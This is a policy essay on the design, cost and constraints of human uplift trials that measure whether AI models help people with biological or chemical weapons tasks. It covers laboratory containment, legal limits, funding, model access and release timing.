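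The pilot had too few people to measure uplift, but it revealed things that a larger trial might miss. An observer watched each participant. In early sessions, observers noticed that a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. *Principles and Guidelines* gives nearly the opposite advice. Description is the better aim when a developer wants to know where to put a safeguard, but a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know how large the effect is, which a study of ten people cannot show.

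*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on computers, without a laboratory. This is the Scale AI study, run with SecureBio, in which novices with models outscored expert virologists on VCT. It had 57 participants and eight sets of problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, were randomly assigned to one condition or the other, and most did a single long task.

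Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On VCT, novices scored only 5% without models, less than a fifth of their score with them. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

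In one long virology task, the internet group did slightly better, at 58% against 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so they suspect that much of the help models usually give is in finding the right source. The task had other problems, including a section of the instructions that the organisers left out by mistake.

A comparison with Active Site shows what this design loses. The two trials took place at about the same time, and participants used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models roughly tripled novices' accuracy on screen but made no detectable difference to the main outcome in the laboratory. The cheaper trial alone would have given a much more alarming picture of what novices could do.

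**A written plan.** Anthropic's written trials are shorter still. Its 2025 weapon-acquisition trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people, with or without Claude, up to two days. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in these trials notable and say it contributed to the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has not published what the trials cost. Even at MCNAIR's estimate of $150 to $250 an hour for Anthropic's own scientists, 20 people working two eight-hour days would cost $48,000 to $80,000, plus grading and contractors' fees.

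A written plan gets a score instead of a pass or fail, so each participant provides more information. Even so, a trial with two groups of ten can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 times the standard deviation (the typical spread) of participants' scores. Trials of this size will detect smaller effects sometimes and miss them at other times.

A later series may show this happening. *Section 2*, the online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures in a written virology protocol with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The newest model had the best result, as one would expect, but Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor. Opus 4.6 might have been less helpful on this task, or its group of participants might have been weaker.

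The larger limitation of a written trial is that nobody tries to carry out the plan. A plan may fail in the laboratory even if graders find no mistakes in it. A flawed plan may also succeed, because a competent person may notice and correct a mistake when an experiment goes wrong. Written trials are most useful for ruling out danger. If a group with a model and two free days can't produce a plan that looks workable on paper, which was still the case with Mythos Preview, it is unlikely to do better in a laboratory.

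### Trials of expert teams

All the laboratory evidence so far concerns novices, but Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical level are partly about helping people who are already skilled. The results for novices may not apply to them. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which their own participants struggled to do. If so, a model that barely helps an undergraduate could help a virologist considerably. Righetti considers trials of expert teams essential, but expects them to be substantially harder to run.

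A trial of experts would be harder to staff than Active Site's, which could advertise at universities and on social media for people with no experience. The organizers would have to find people with rare skills who can spare the time, and if the experts work in teams, each team counts as only one result. To detect a difference of one standard deviation in the teams' scores, a trial would need about 17 teams in each of two groups. With three people to a team, that makes 102 experts, 50% more than the 68 virologists who wrote questions for VCT. If they worked Active Site's 156 hours at $150 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $2.4 million, more than Active Site's whole trial cost. A shorter trial would be cheaper, but a few days may not be enough for a team to get far with a new design.

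Scoring a new design is harder because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Active Site could count living cells with a machine and compare the DNA a participant produced with a reference sequence. It could also break its tasks into steps because the route was already known. But two expert teams working on a new design might take entirely different routes to the same goal, which makes it difficult to say which is further along.

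MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* warns that evaluations which depend on slow expert judgement may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster. It recommends that developers and outside groups build new automated tests of the main obstacles to making a catastrophic weapon, and raises concern that Anthropic had produced none for CB-2 since at least late May 2026. Given the gap between the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site, a high score on such a test may not predict what a team can achieve.

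The third difficulty is oversight. Skilled scientists given a capable model and an open-ended problem might discover something dangerous, even in a trial that never mentions weapons, whereas novices following known methods with harmless materials are unlikely to. The organisers would need reviewers who can recognise a hazardous idea as it emerges and have the authority to stop the work. An ordinary ethics board protects the participants and usually lacks this expertise. The organisers would also have to decide beforehand what to do with the records.

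A proxy task such as Anthropic's crop-protection exercise reduces the risk, but it suits biology better than chemistry, where neither laboratory trial offers guidance. Active Site says its method could be extended to PhD students and to chemical synthesis. PhD students would be a sensible next step, since they are far easier to recruit than world-leading specialists and could do tasks with known answers. Extending the method to synthesis would mean designing and piloting new tasks, which would repeat much of the preparation that made the first trial expensive.

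## Laboratories for testing AI advice in practice

A trial that ends in a laboratory experiment needs a host laboratory as well as money. The host needs a room with the right containment, any permits the materials require, insurance that covers visiting participants, and trained staff to supervise. It also needs an ethics board to approve the study of human participants and a biosafety committee to approve the laboratory work. The laboratory's owner has to be willing to let inexperienced people follow a chatbot's instructions there.

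Laboratories may be scarce because too few suitable rooms exist, or because too few owners of suitable rooms will host the work. New buildings would relieve a shortage of rooms, but a university that fears an accident or bad publicity would still refuse.

### Which tests need which laboratory

Most proxy tasks fit in the lower two of the four biosafety levels (BSL).

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions | Tests of AI advice that would normally fit |
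|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Basic hygiene, open benches | Tasks with common laboratory bacteria, as in the Los Alamos pilot |
| BSL-2 | Cause disease that is rarely serious | Restricted access, cabinets for work that creates spray | Growing human cells and harmless viruses, as in Active Site's trial |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease, often when inhaled | Double-door entry, inward airflow, filtered exhaust | Checks on some dangerous pathogens, by trained staff only |
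| BSL-4 | Cause lethal disease, usually with no treatment | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets | Checks on the most dangerous pathogens, by trained staff only |

To choose a containment level, a laboratory has to assess both the organism and what people will do with it, as *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* explains (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026).

BSL-2 laboratories are common in universities, hospitals and biotechnology companies. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports rough estimates by two experts of how many Americans have the means to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of about 100,000 life-science faculty and doctoral students had both the basic skills and access to cell-culture equipment. Michael Montague assumed that only one laboratory in ten had the right equipment. Even the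 lower estimate leaves far more laboratories than a few trials would need, though neither expert was estimating how much bench space is free for trials.

A laboratory with the right equipment may still be unavailable. Few university departments could move their own scientists out for the eight weeks that Active Site's trial took. Developers can solve this problem by renting laboratory space, at least for work at BSL-2.

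### Why an owner might refuse

Romero-Severson and colleagues advise supervising novice participants at all times and using materials that stay harmless even if someone mixes them wrongly. They also recommend a formal ethics review even where the law does not require one, because it helps establish that the research is legitimate.

Accident records give laboratory owners some reason for caution. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that attributed 69% of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021 to staff not following procedures correctly. In a separate survey, about 43% of students answered questions about laboratory ventilation correctly, compared with 69% of laboratory workers. People in their first week of laboratory work would presumably do worse than either group, and an insurer is likely to ask about them.

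The legal position can also be unclear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI might help with weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The risk is greatest for uplift trials that involve real experiments. Using a harmless proxy removes most of this risk, but university lawyers may still be concerned about a proposal that mentions bioweapons.

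This evidence makes a shortage of host institutions plausible but does not show how severe it is. Los Alamos avoided the problem by using its own staff and laboratory. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans against 14 things that a workable protocol should contain, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and does not blame the delay on a lack of hosts. Few laboratory trials have been published, which may be because laboratory owners refuse to host them or because few developers have asked.

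### High-containment laboratories and listed pathogens

Laboratories are much scarcer at the higher biosafety levels, but no comprehensive international registry exists, so their exact number is unknown. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47% of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. The World Health Organization reported only 43 BSL-4 laboratories, and the Global BioLabs project counted 69 in 2023.

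Some of this disagreement comes from what people count. Koblentz (2023) told the US Congress that the figure of 69 included laboratories that were planned or under construction. The 69 were in 27 countries, with 26 of the laboratories in Europe and 20 in Asia. An evaluator who needs a laboratory this year can use only those in operation, and by this count there must be fewer than 69 of them.

In the United States, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the government, even if their laboratory has the right containment. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which had approved 181 of them to work with these agents at BSL-3 and eight at BSL-4. The figure of 181 is consistent with the roughly 1,650 American laboratories in the worldwide count, since one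 organisation can have several laboratories and much BSL-3 work involves organisms that are not select agents.

To register, a laboratory must describe the work, the rooms and everyone who will have access, and then undergo an inspection. This can be slow. The programme had 15 new applications to consider in 2024 and approved seven, one of which had been submitted in 2019. Registered laboratories can change their plans more easily, and officials approved 677 requests to add or modify a description of the work in the same year. A developer that needed a real pathogen would therefore do much better to find a registered laboratory to host the work than to apply for its own registration.

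The personnel check is lighter than the investigation for a security clearance. The Federal Bureau of Investigation searches electronic records for any of the legal grounds for barring someone, and an approval lasts three years. The check ruled out 18 people in 2024, and 8,902 people had access at the end of that year. That is a large pool compared with developers' expert panels, but permission to handle a pathogen is not evidence that someone can judge an attack plan or test an AI model.

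Ownership limits which laboratories an AI developer can hire. Of the 181 organisations approved for BSL-3, 85 belong to federal, state or local government, 69 are academic, 16 are commercial and 11 are private non-profits. None of the eight approved for BSL-4 is commercial. A developer could perhaps hire a company for BSL-3 work, but for BSL-4 work it would need the cooperation of a government agency, a university or a non-profit.

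These rules apply to possessing the organism, so a team that tests a model's advice with a harmless substitute does not have to register. The small number of BSL-4 laboratories therefore has little effect on novice trials, and matters only if someone wants to check the substitute against the real organism.

### Chemical laboratories and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemistry has no equivalent of the four biosafety levels. Whether a laboratory is suitable depends on its ventilation, its arrangements for toxic waste and emergencies, and which chemicals it can legally make. For the chemicals that matter most here, the law is by far the tightest constraint.

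The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, puts chemicals that serve as weapons and have few or no peaceful uses on a list called Schedule 1. Nerve agents such as sarin are on it. A country may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never have more than one tonne in total. The convention also limits where people can make them:

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit on production | Declared to international inspectors |
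|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | All four | Within the national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One further facility per country | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities with government approval | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The exemption in the last row does not cover protective purposes, and even a small test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent is most naturally classed as protective. On that reading, a country could have at most two places to run the test. Lawyers might classify it as research, but national criminal law would still apply, and no sensible laboratory would proceed without asking the government.

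In the United Kingdom, the small-scale facility is at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. Specialists at such a facility could check whether a model's advice was sound, possibly without making anything, but they could hardly have 150 undergraduates try the advice there. Much of what the specialists found would probably be classified, so outside evaluators would have to rely on the government's account.

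The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, also relies on a network of roughly thirty "designated laboratories" in member countries to identify chemicals in samples, for example from the site of an alleged attack. To join the network and stay in it, laboratories must do well in regular tests in which they analyse samples of unknown content. They could be very good at checking what a test of AI advice had produced, but designation gives them no extra right to make chemical weapons, and the network was not set up to assess AI models.

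Tests can use ordinary chemistry, such as making a medicine, as a safe proxy for weapons work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4, ChemCrow and Coscientist, which planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment. Those experiments show that a language model's chemical plans can work in practice, but they did not test weapons risk or compare novices who had a model with novices who did not.

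AI developers' public evidence on chemical weapons does not yet include laboratory tests of chemical procedures. Anthropic used written plans and chemists' ratings, and OpenAI's tests were biological. Developers may have private results and governments may have classified ones, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether the chemists' ratings were right.

### Laboratory work that OpenAI has published

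In biology, OpenAI has published two substantial laboratory projects, both on harmless systems. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a standard method of joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. GPT-5 suggested changes, and scientists tried them and gave the model the results for the next round. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

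The project also shows why one experiment is not enough. The scientists first tried each suggestion once, and when they retested the eight best, many did less well. Only the repeats showed which improvements were real, so an evaluator who stopped after the first success could easily overrate a model's advice.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported a much larger project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Ginkgo has a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers submit online. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design more. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the best previous result. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous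 lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% increase in yield.

People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures, and the project covered only one protein. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) cautions against crediting the AI with all of the gains. The project is also limited as evidence about weapons risk because GPT-5 was improving a process that already worked, in a laboratory run by professionals, whereas most of Active Site's novices never got their process to work.

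The project does suggest that a model can make up for some missing know-how through repeated trials. A novice working by hand may manage a few attempts a week, while a model with a robotic laboratory can try thousands of variants and keep the ones that work.

### Automated and contract laboratories

Robots could therefore ease the shortage for some tests. A cloud laboratory already has rooms, equipment and staff, and it can repeat an experiment in nearly the same way for each new model. That would help a developer test whether a model's protocol works, or compare the quality of different models' protocols.

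*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every uplift trial include three conditions: people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. Without the AI-only condition, it is hard to tell whether people improved on what the AI could do alone or made the result worse. In a laboratory, that condition requires a robot to do the physical work. The robot cannot show whether a novice could carry out the same protocol, because it replaces the manual skill in question.

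Robots also have weaknesses. In the Red Queen Bio project, a robot repeated one of GPT-5's modified procedures and achieved a 2.1-fold improvement, compared with 2.4-fold when people did it. But the robot's yields were about a tenth of those people obtained. The robot was accurate enough to rank two procedures, but its low yields could have caused a sound procedure to fail a test of whether it produced a useful amount.

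Progress in this area is quick. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a robot that grew cells about as well as people did. They also report on ABC-Bench, a set of biological tasks for AI agents. In ABC-Bench, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three laboratory checks.

Contract laboratories, where people do experiments for paying customers, have trained staff who can notice when a procedure is going wrong, unlike robotic laboratories. They may also be easier to persuade than a university, since hosting other people's work is their business. But a contractor needs to know what it is testing to judge the risk, and explaining the weapons scenario behind an experiment exposes more people to hazardous information. If the evaluator conceals the scenario, the order may look much like one from an attacker.

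Attackers could use the same services. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that cloud laboratories and AI tools may spread knowledge and skills that have historically been barriers to making weapons, though people remain essential for oversight. Novice trials are reassuring largely because laboratory work is difficult to do by hand. If an attacker could have a robot do the difficult steps, novices' failures at the bench would be weak evidence that the danger is low.

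Cloud laboratories need to check who their customers are and what they want to make. The automatic checks that OpenAI describes for the Ginkgo project confirmed that the robots could physically carry out each experiment, not that the experiment was safe. This hardly mattered in that project, because the ingredients and the protein were harmless. It would matter a great deal if an evaluator connected a helpful-only model to a laboratory that could make many different things, because the evaluator would then have built the system that people worry about.

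Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues found in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that none of the small studies published at the time had assessed how the risk changes when someone combines language models, specialised biological models and robots. They also knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological sequences or structures. ABC-Bench has since begun to test language models that direct robots, but its three checks of DNA assembly cover only a small part of the problem.

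### Does success on a proxy predict success on the real task?

Harmless proxies make most laboratory testing possible, but they are useful only if people who do well on the proxy would also tend to do well on the dangerous task. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five things that a good task needs, in order of importance. It should be safe, and hard enough that almost nobody succeeds without AI, or the trial will have no room to detect an improvement. It should also resemble what an attacker would do, consist of parts that people can attempt separately, and have results that do not depend on an observer's opinion.

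Some of these aims conflict. The Los Alamos task was safe, but too many people completed it without AI, though hints from experts had made it easier. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic enough would take an "immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. They suggest making a realistic task harder instead, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples. That would probably separate the groups better, but mislabelling could turn the trial into a test of spotting mislabelled tubes. How much a model helps with that may have little to do with how much it would help an attacker.

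Pannu and colleagues argue that tests should focus on dangerous capabilities, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, rather than on listed organisms, because biologists can move parts and methods from one organism to another. This gives some support to proxies, since if the same skill matters across many organisms, an evaluator can measure it in a harmless one. The support is weaker for laboratory proxies than for tests of knowledge, because the physical difficulty of a procedure can vary considerably between organisms.

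The direct way to settle this would be to have many people attempt both tasks and see whether the same people succeed at each. For a dangerous pathogen, access rules and the danger to participants make this practically impossible with novices. People who can get into a high-containment laboratory already have the training that novices lack, so an evaluator could not learn much about novices from their results.

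Vaccaro and colleagues propose an indirect check. Evaluators would describe each task along several dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and test whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. The researchers suggest requiring an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25 before applying the findings to less similar tasks. *R*² is the share of the variation in one set of results that another can predict, and "out-of-sample" means the prediction has to work on new data. This threshold is modest, because a proxy that only just passed would leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, even between safe and similar tasks.

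Researchers would still have to extrapolate from safe tasks to a dangerous one. As with benchmarks and written plans, it is easier to extrapolate from failure than from success, but in these tests that holds only if the attacker has no robot or skilled accomplice to help with the steps the novices failed.

Laboratory proxies assume that people's results with harmless organisms predict their results with dangerous ones. For trained scientists, it may be possible to test this assumption without breaking any rules. High-containment laboratories commonly train new staff on harmless organisms before letting them handle dangerous ones. If several laboratories recorded how often each trainee failed at the same routine procedure in both settings, evaluators could see how well the first set of results predicted the second. Nobody would have to make a weapon, because the work would be part of the laboratories'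 normal research, and the laboratories already have the rooms, permits and staff. They could publish a single correlation and keep the details private. The study would not directly show how novices perform, and chemistry would need a separate study at the few sites that can lawfully make Schedule 1 chemicals.

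## Whether experts, money, time or model access is the limit

A test needs laboratory space, people, money, time and access to the model, and plenty of one seldom makes up for a lack of another. The binding constraint is the input that would produce more tests if it were increased, when increasing the others would not.

Suppose an evaluator has enough money for four uplift trials, staff for one and model access for half of one. Half a trial's worth of access is realistic: the European code's guideline of 20 business days would cover about half of Active Site's 39 sessions. The number of trials the evaluator can complete is the smallest of the three figures, rounded down:

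$$\text{trials} = \lfloor \min(\text{money},\ \text{staff},\ \text{access}) \rfloor$$

| Change | Money | Staff | Access | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Twice the money | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Twice the staff | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Twice the access | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four times the access | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Twice the staff and four times the access | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

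Doubling this evaluator's budget would achieve nothing. Doubling its access would allow one trial, but after that more access would be useless without more staff. In practice the inputs are less separate, since money can hire staff, though this takes time. The best evidence that an input is the limit would be a case where someone increased it and more or better tests followed.

### People who can run trials

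Luca Righetti, who helped lead the Active Site trial, argues in his essay for METR that the main barrier to more trials is talent rather than cost. He mainly means operations staff, who recruit participants, get approval from an ethics board and keep a study running for weeks. He thinks a trial like Active Site's should have happened earlier but was delayed by the work of setting up something so new.

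Righetti describes a different shortage from the usual one, which concerns virologists and weapons specialists. Hospitals and drug companies employ many people who run trials, and most of the job requires no knowledge of weapons, so evaluators might find some of the missing staff outside biosecurity. Other parts of the work are less standard, such as teaching novices to get the most out of a new model or searching hundreds of pages of chat for bad advice.

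If know-how is the limit, a team that has run one trial should be able to run the next more quickly. MATS's *Active Site*, a notice recruiting research fellows to work with the group, gives some sign of this by mentioning a new study of novices in 2026, only a year after the first trial. But the team presumably needed new money as well, so the case doesn't show whether know-how or money is the limit.

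Righetti also has a stake in the answer. His essay encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, which was advertising for scientists and operators when it published its results. An employer with vacancies is likely to notice a shortage of applicants. Still, few other people have run a trial of this size, and Righetti would have had an equally good reason to complain about a lack of money.

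### Money

The main pooled source of money is the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. The Forum says the fund has had a little over $10 million in all. That would cover five trials at $1.9 million each, but the fund also supports work on cybersecurity and AI agents.

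The terms of the grants matter as much as the total. The fund's call for biosecurity and cybersecurity projects offered $350,000 to $600,000 for a year or less, according to the listing site fundsforNGOs. VCT, at an estimated $400,000, would have fitted within those limits. A trial like Active Site's would have cost at least three times the maximum and taken too long. Active Site got its money through a separate arrangement, but an unknown team answering the call could hardly have proposed such a trial.

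If money is the limit, larger grants should bring in new teams, and one recent grant will test this. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, a team at the University of Virginia received $3.4 million in September 2026. The team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields and assign them at random to use either a leading model or web search to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Staff at the firm Signature Science will then score each protocol and try to carry it out without knowing which group it came from. The grant also pays for research on removing risky knowledge from models, so the cost of the trial alone is unclear.

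The Virginia grant has put a university in charge of a large trial, which supports the view that money matters. But the laboratory work went to a contractor that had already helped Anthropic build virology tasks. A few more grants of this size would show whether other contractors can do the work or whether every new team hires the same ones.

SecureBio is the best example of funding leading to more staff. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the team tripled in size during 2025 and could run several large projects in parallel. A multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving allowed it to hire and plan further ahead, and it also earned money by licensing its tests to several developers. A small grant does much less. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records one of $37,000, which would pay for about 250 hours of a specialist's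 time at $150 an hour. The larger SecureBio team mainly produced more benchmarks, pre-release assessments and safeguards, and did not produce another laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's. This suggests that organisations first spend new money on more of the work they already know how to do.

Government money can also go to work other than testing models. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the companies are contributing credits and model access rather than cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the laboratory will start with detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. It will want people who understand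 both biology and AI, so it could make hiring harder for evaluators.

A more relevant part of the same package is an extra £120 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says the money will support testing and research. The institute also works on hacking and other risks, so chemistry and biology will get only a share. In the United States, by contrast, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that budget cuts proposed in 2025 threatened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing models, even though the administration's own AI plan relied on it.

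### Access to the models

SecureBio puts more weight on what developers let outsiders do. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, it complains that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the testers examine, and that companies are not obliged to act on the findings.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of model access. Evaluators usually get only black-box access, which lets them ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train the model further on examples they choose. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including how its weights respond to training.

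Deeper access to a model can save evaluators work. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs can estimate how often it would give a certain answer without asking the same question hundreds of times. Training the model further can bring out abilities that refusals hide. An evaluator without early access has to use the released product, where limits on the number of questions may prevent a statistically useful result.

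If access is the limit, the same testers should learn more with more access. SecureBio's work for OpenAI comes close to showing this, since SecureBio learned more about GPT-5.6 Sol, which came in a helpful-only version, than about GPT-5.5, which did not. But the better access only improved a test that was going to happen anyway and did not lead to an additional one.

The one-week limit on the GPT-5.5 test is a less convincing explanation. SecureBio's three scientists spent only 22 hours on the test, compared with the 120 hours that three people could work full-time in five days. More days alone might not have helped much, because the scientists may have had other work or seen little point in collecting more refusals.

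Model access is a smaller obstacle for trials that use models already on sale, as Active Site's did. Even these trials can need some help from the developer. McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed people familiar with uplift studies, note that a study that measures the most a model can do may require versions without safeguards.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Charnock and colleagues list the risk of leaking trade secrets and ways around safeguards, and the staff time needed to set up secure access and supervise visitors. A developer may have few employees with experience of this work, and they may be busy. A developer that seems to be refusing access may therefore lack the staff to provide it.

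### Release schedules

Righetti also blames timing. A developer typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a serious trial takes months to prepare and weeks to run. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory. The team gave participants GPT-5 for about the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for about the last five, too late for either to have much effect on the result. Hong and colleagues published their findings on the previous summer's models in February 2026.

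More time before a release should produce deeper tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks mostly rely on existing tools and find the obvious problems. With 20 business days or more, they can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix those that went wrong. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. But even 20 business days is too short for a trial like Active Site's, and no developer appears to have held back a model to wait for one. A longer wait could also mean that the developer keeps changing the model and releases a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

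These diagnoses concern different tests, so they conflict less than they seem to. For tests before a model's release, the most likely limits are time and access to the model, since the questions and some of the experts already exist. For laboratory trials of novices, the evidence weakly favours Righetti's view: the models were available and the first trial was funded, yet hardly anyone has run a second. A trial of expert teams could need about a hundred scientists with rare skills, so the supply of experts would probably be the limit.

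### What each remedy saves

A remedy helps only if it saves whichever of experts, money, time or model access is in short supply, and several popular remedies save one of these by using more of another.

| Remedy | What it mainly saves | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials twice a year that cover several models | Delay before each release | A permanent team |
| A shared trial team | Preparation | Operations staff |
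| Reuse of old trial records | Participants and laboratory time | Experts to judge advice |
| Automated grading with expert checks | Expert hours | A reliable sample of expert marks |
| Fellowships and training | Nothing at first, staff later | Experienced mentors |
| Longer access | Shallow or failed tests | More expert hours |
| Pooled funding | Each funder's money | Someone able to run the work |

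Righetti proposes large trials of the leading models about every six months. Between trials, developers would keep running benchmarks on every release. The trials would show what a given benchmark score means for people in a laboratory. A new model with a similar score would then be no surprise, while a much higher score would be a reason for caution. He also suggests that organisers could keep recruiting participants as new models came out, if decision-makers needed constant evidence.

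Righetti says that adding a model to an existing trial is straightforward. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in Active Site's trial, but such a trial measures only the models' combined effect. To find out which of four models is most dangerous, organisers need a separate group for each. At 83 people per group, the earlier example's figure for detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, four separate trials would need 664 people. One trial with four AI groups and a shared internet group would need 415, which is still far more than anyone has recruited for such a trial.

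The timetable could also leave a new model untested for up to six months if it were released just too late for one trial, and the next trial might run for two months. If the analysis then took as long as Active Site's, the public would get the result more than a year after the model's release. Developers could see the result earlier, and an experienced team could probably work faster. Nobody has yet run trials on this schedule.

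A team that served several developers would pay many of the fixed costs only once. Active Site already works a little like this, since its first trial covered models from three companies. Two trials a year at the price of the first would cost $3.8 million, and reusing the preparation should lower that. But the staff would need permanent jobs, which are hard to fund with one-year grants.

**Reusing trial records.** SecureBio and RAND have tried a cheaper way to keep up with new models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations from Active Site's 2025 trial and confirmed that the models had often given wrong advice. They also compared this advice with newer models' advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

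This work needed no new participants and no laboratory. But participants given better advice might have ignored it or then asked different questions, so the comparison cannot show how many more would have succeeded.

Active Site hopes to go further with a computer simulation of the laboratory, described in the MATS notice. A model would choose a step and get a result based on what happened to real participants who did something similar. Developers could run the simulation on each new model within its release window. Its makers would first have to show that it predicts results they had not used to build it. Even then, it would be least reliable for steps that no participant had tried, and those would be the most interesting ones for a new model to suggest.

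**Automated grading.** The 15 specialists who graded the test of bacterial threats spent an estimated 375 hours on about 4,500 ratings, based on the earlier estimate of 25 hours each. If a program did the grading and experts checked 300 ratings chosen at random, the experts would need only 25 hours in total. If they agreed with the program on 90% of those, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 86.6% and 93.4%.

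However, a program can have high overall agreement with experts and still miss many of the dangerous answers. If 2% of the answers were dangerous, the sample would contain about six of them, and missing half would lower agreement by only one percentage point. Experts should therefore check every answer the program flags as dangerous, and take a larger sample of the answers it clears in the riskiest topics. This would still save most of their time. SecureBio has already used a panel of models to judge whether other models refused its prompts, but that is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar plan would work.

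**Training.** Fellowships could eventually add to the supply of evaluators. Active Site's fellows would analyse trial data, model how people might have done with a different AI system, or build the simulation. In its notice, Active Site asks for people who already work independently, preferably with some knowledge of biology, and offers half an hour of individual mentoring a week. This takes little of the senior staff's time, but it produces analysts rather than the operations people Righetti finds hardest to hire. Coefficient Giving also funds individuals who want to move into biosecurity, which could help someone who has managed medical trials make the move. It is too early to judge either scheme by the trials its recruits have run.

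Charnock and colleagues assume an evaluator's team stays the same size, so longer access to a model requires more expert hours. An evaluator already short of experts would therefore gain little from longer access unless it could drop other work. Standard terms and a named contact at each developer would help it more, because both sides would spend fewer hours negotiating.

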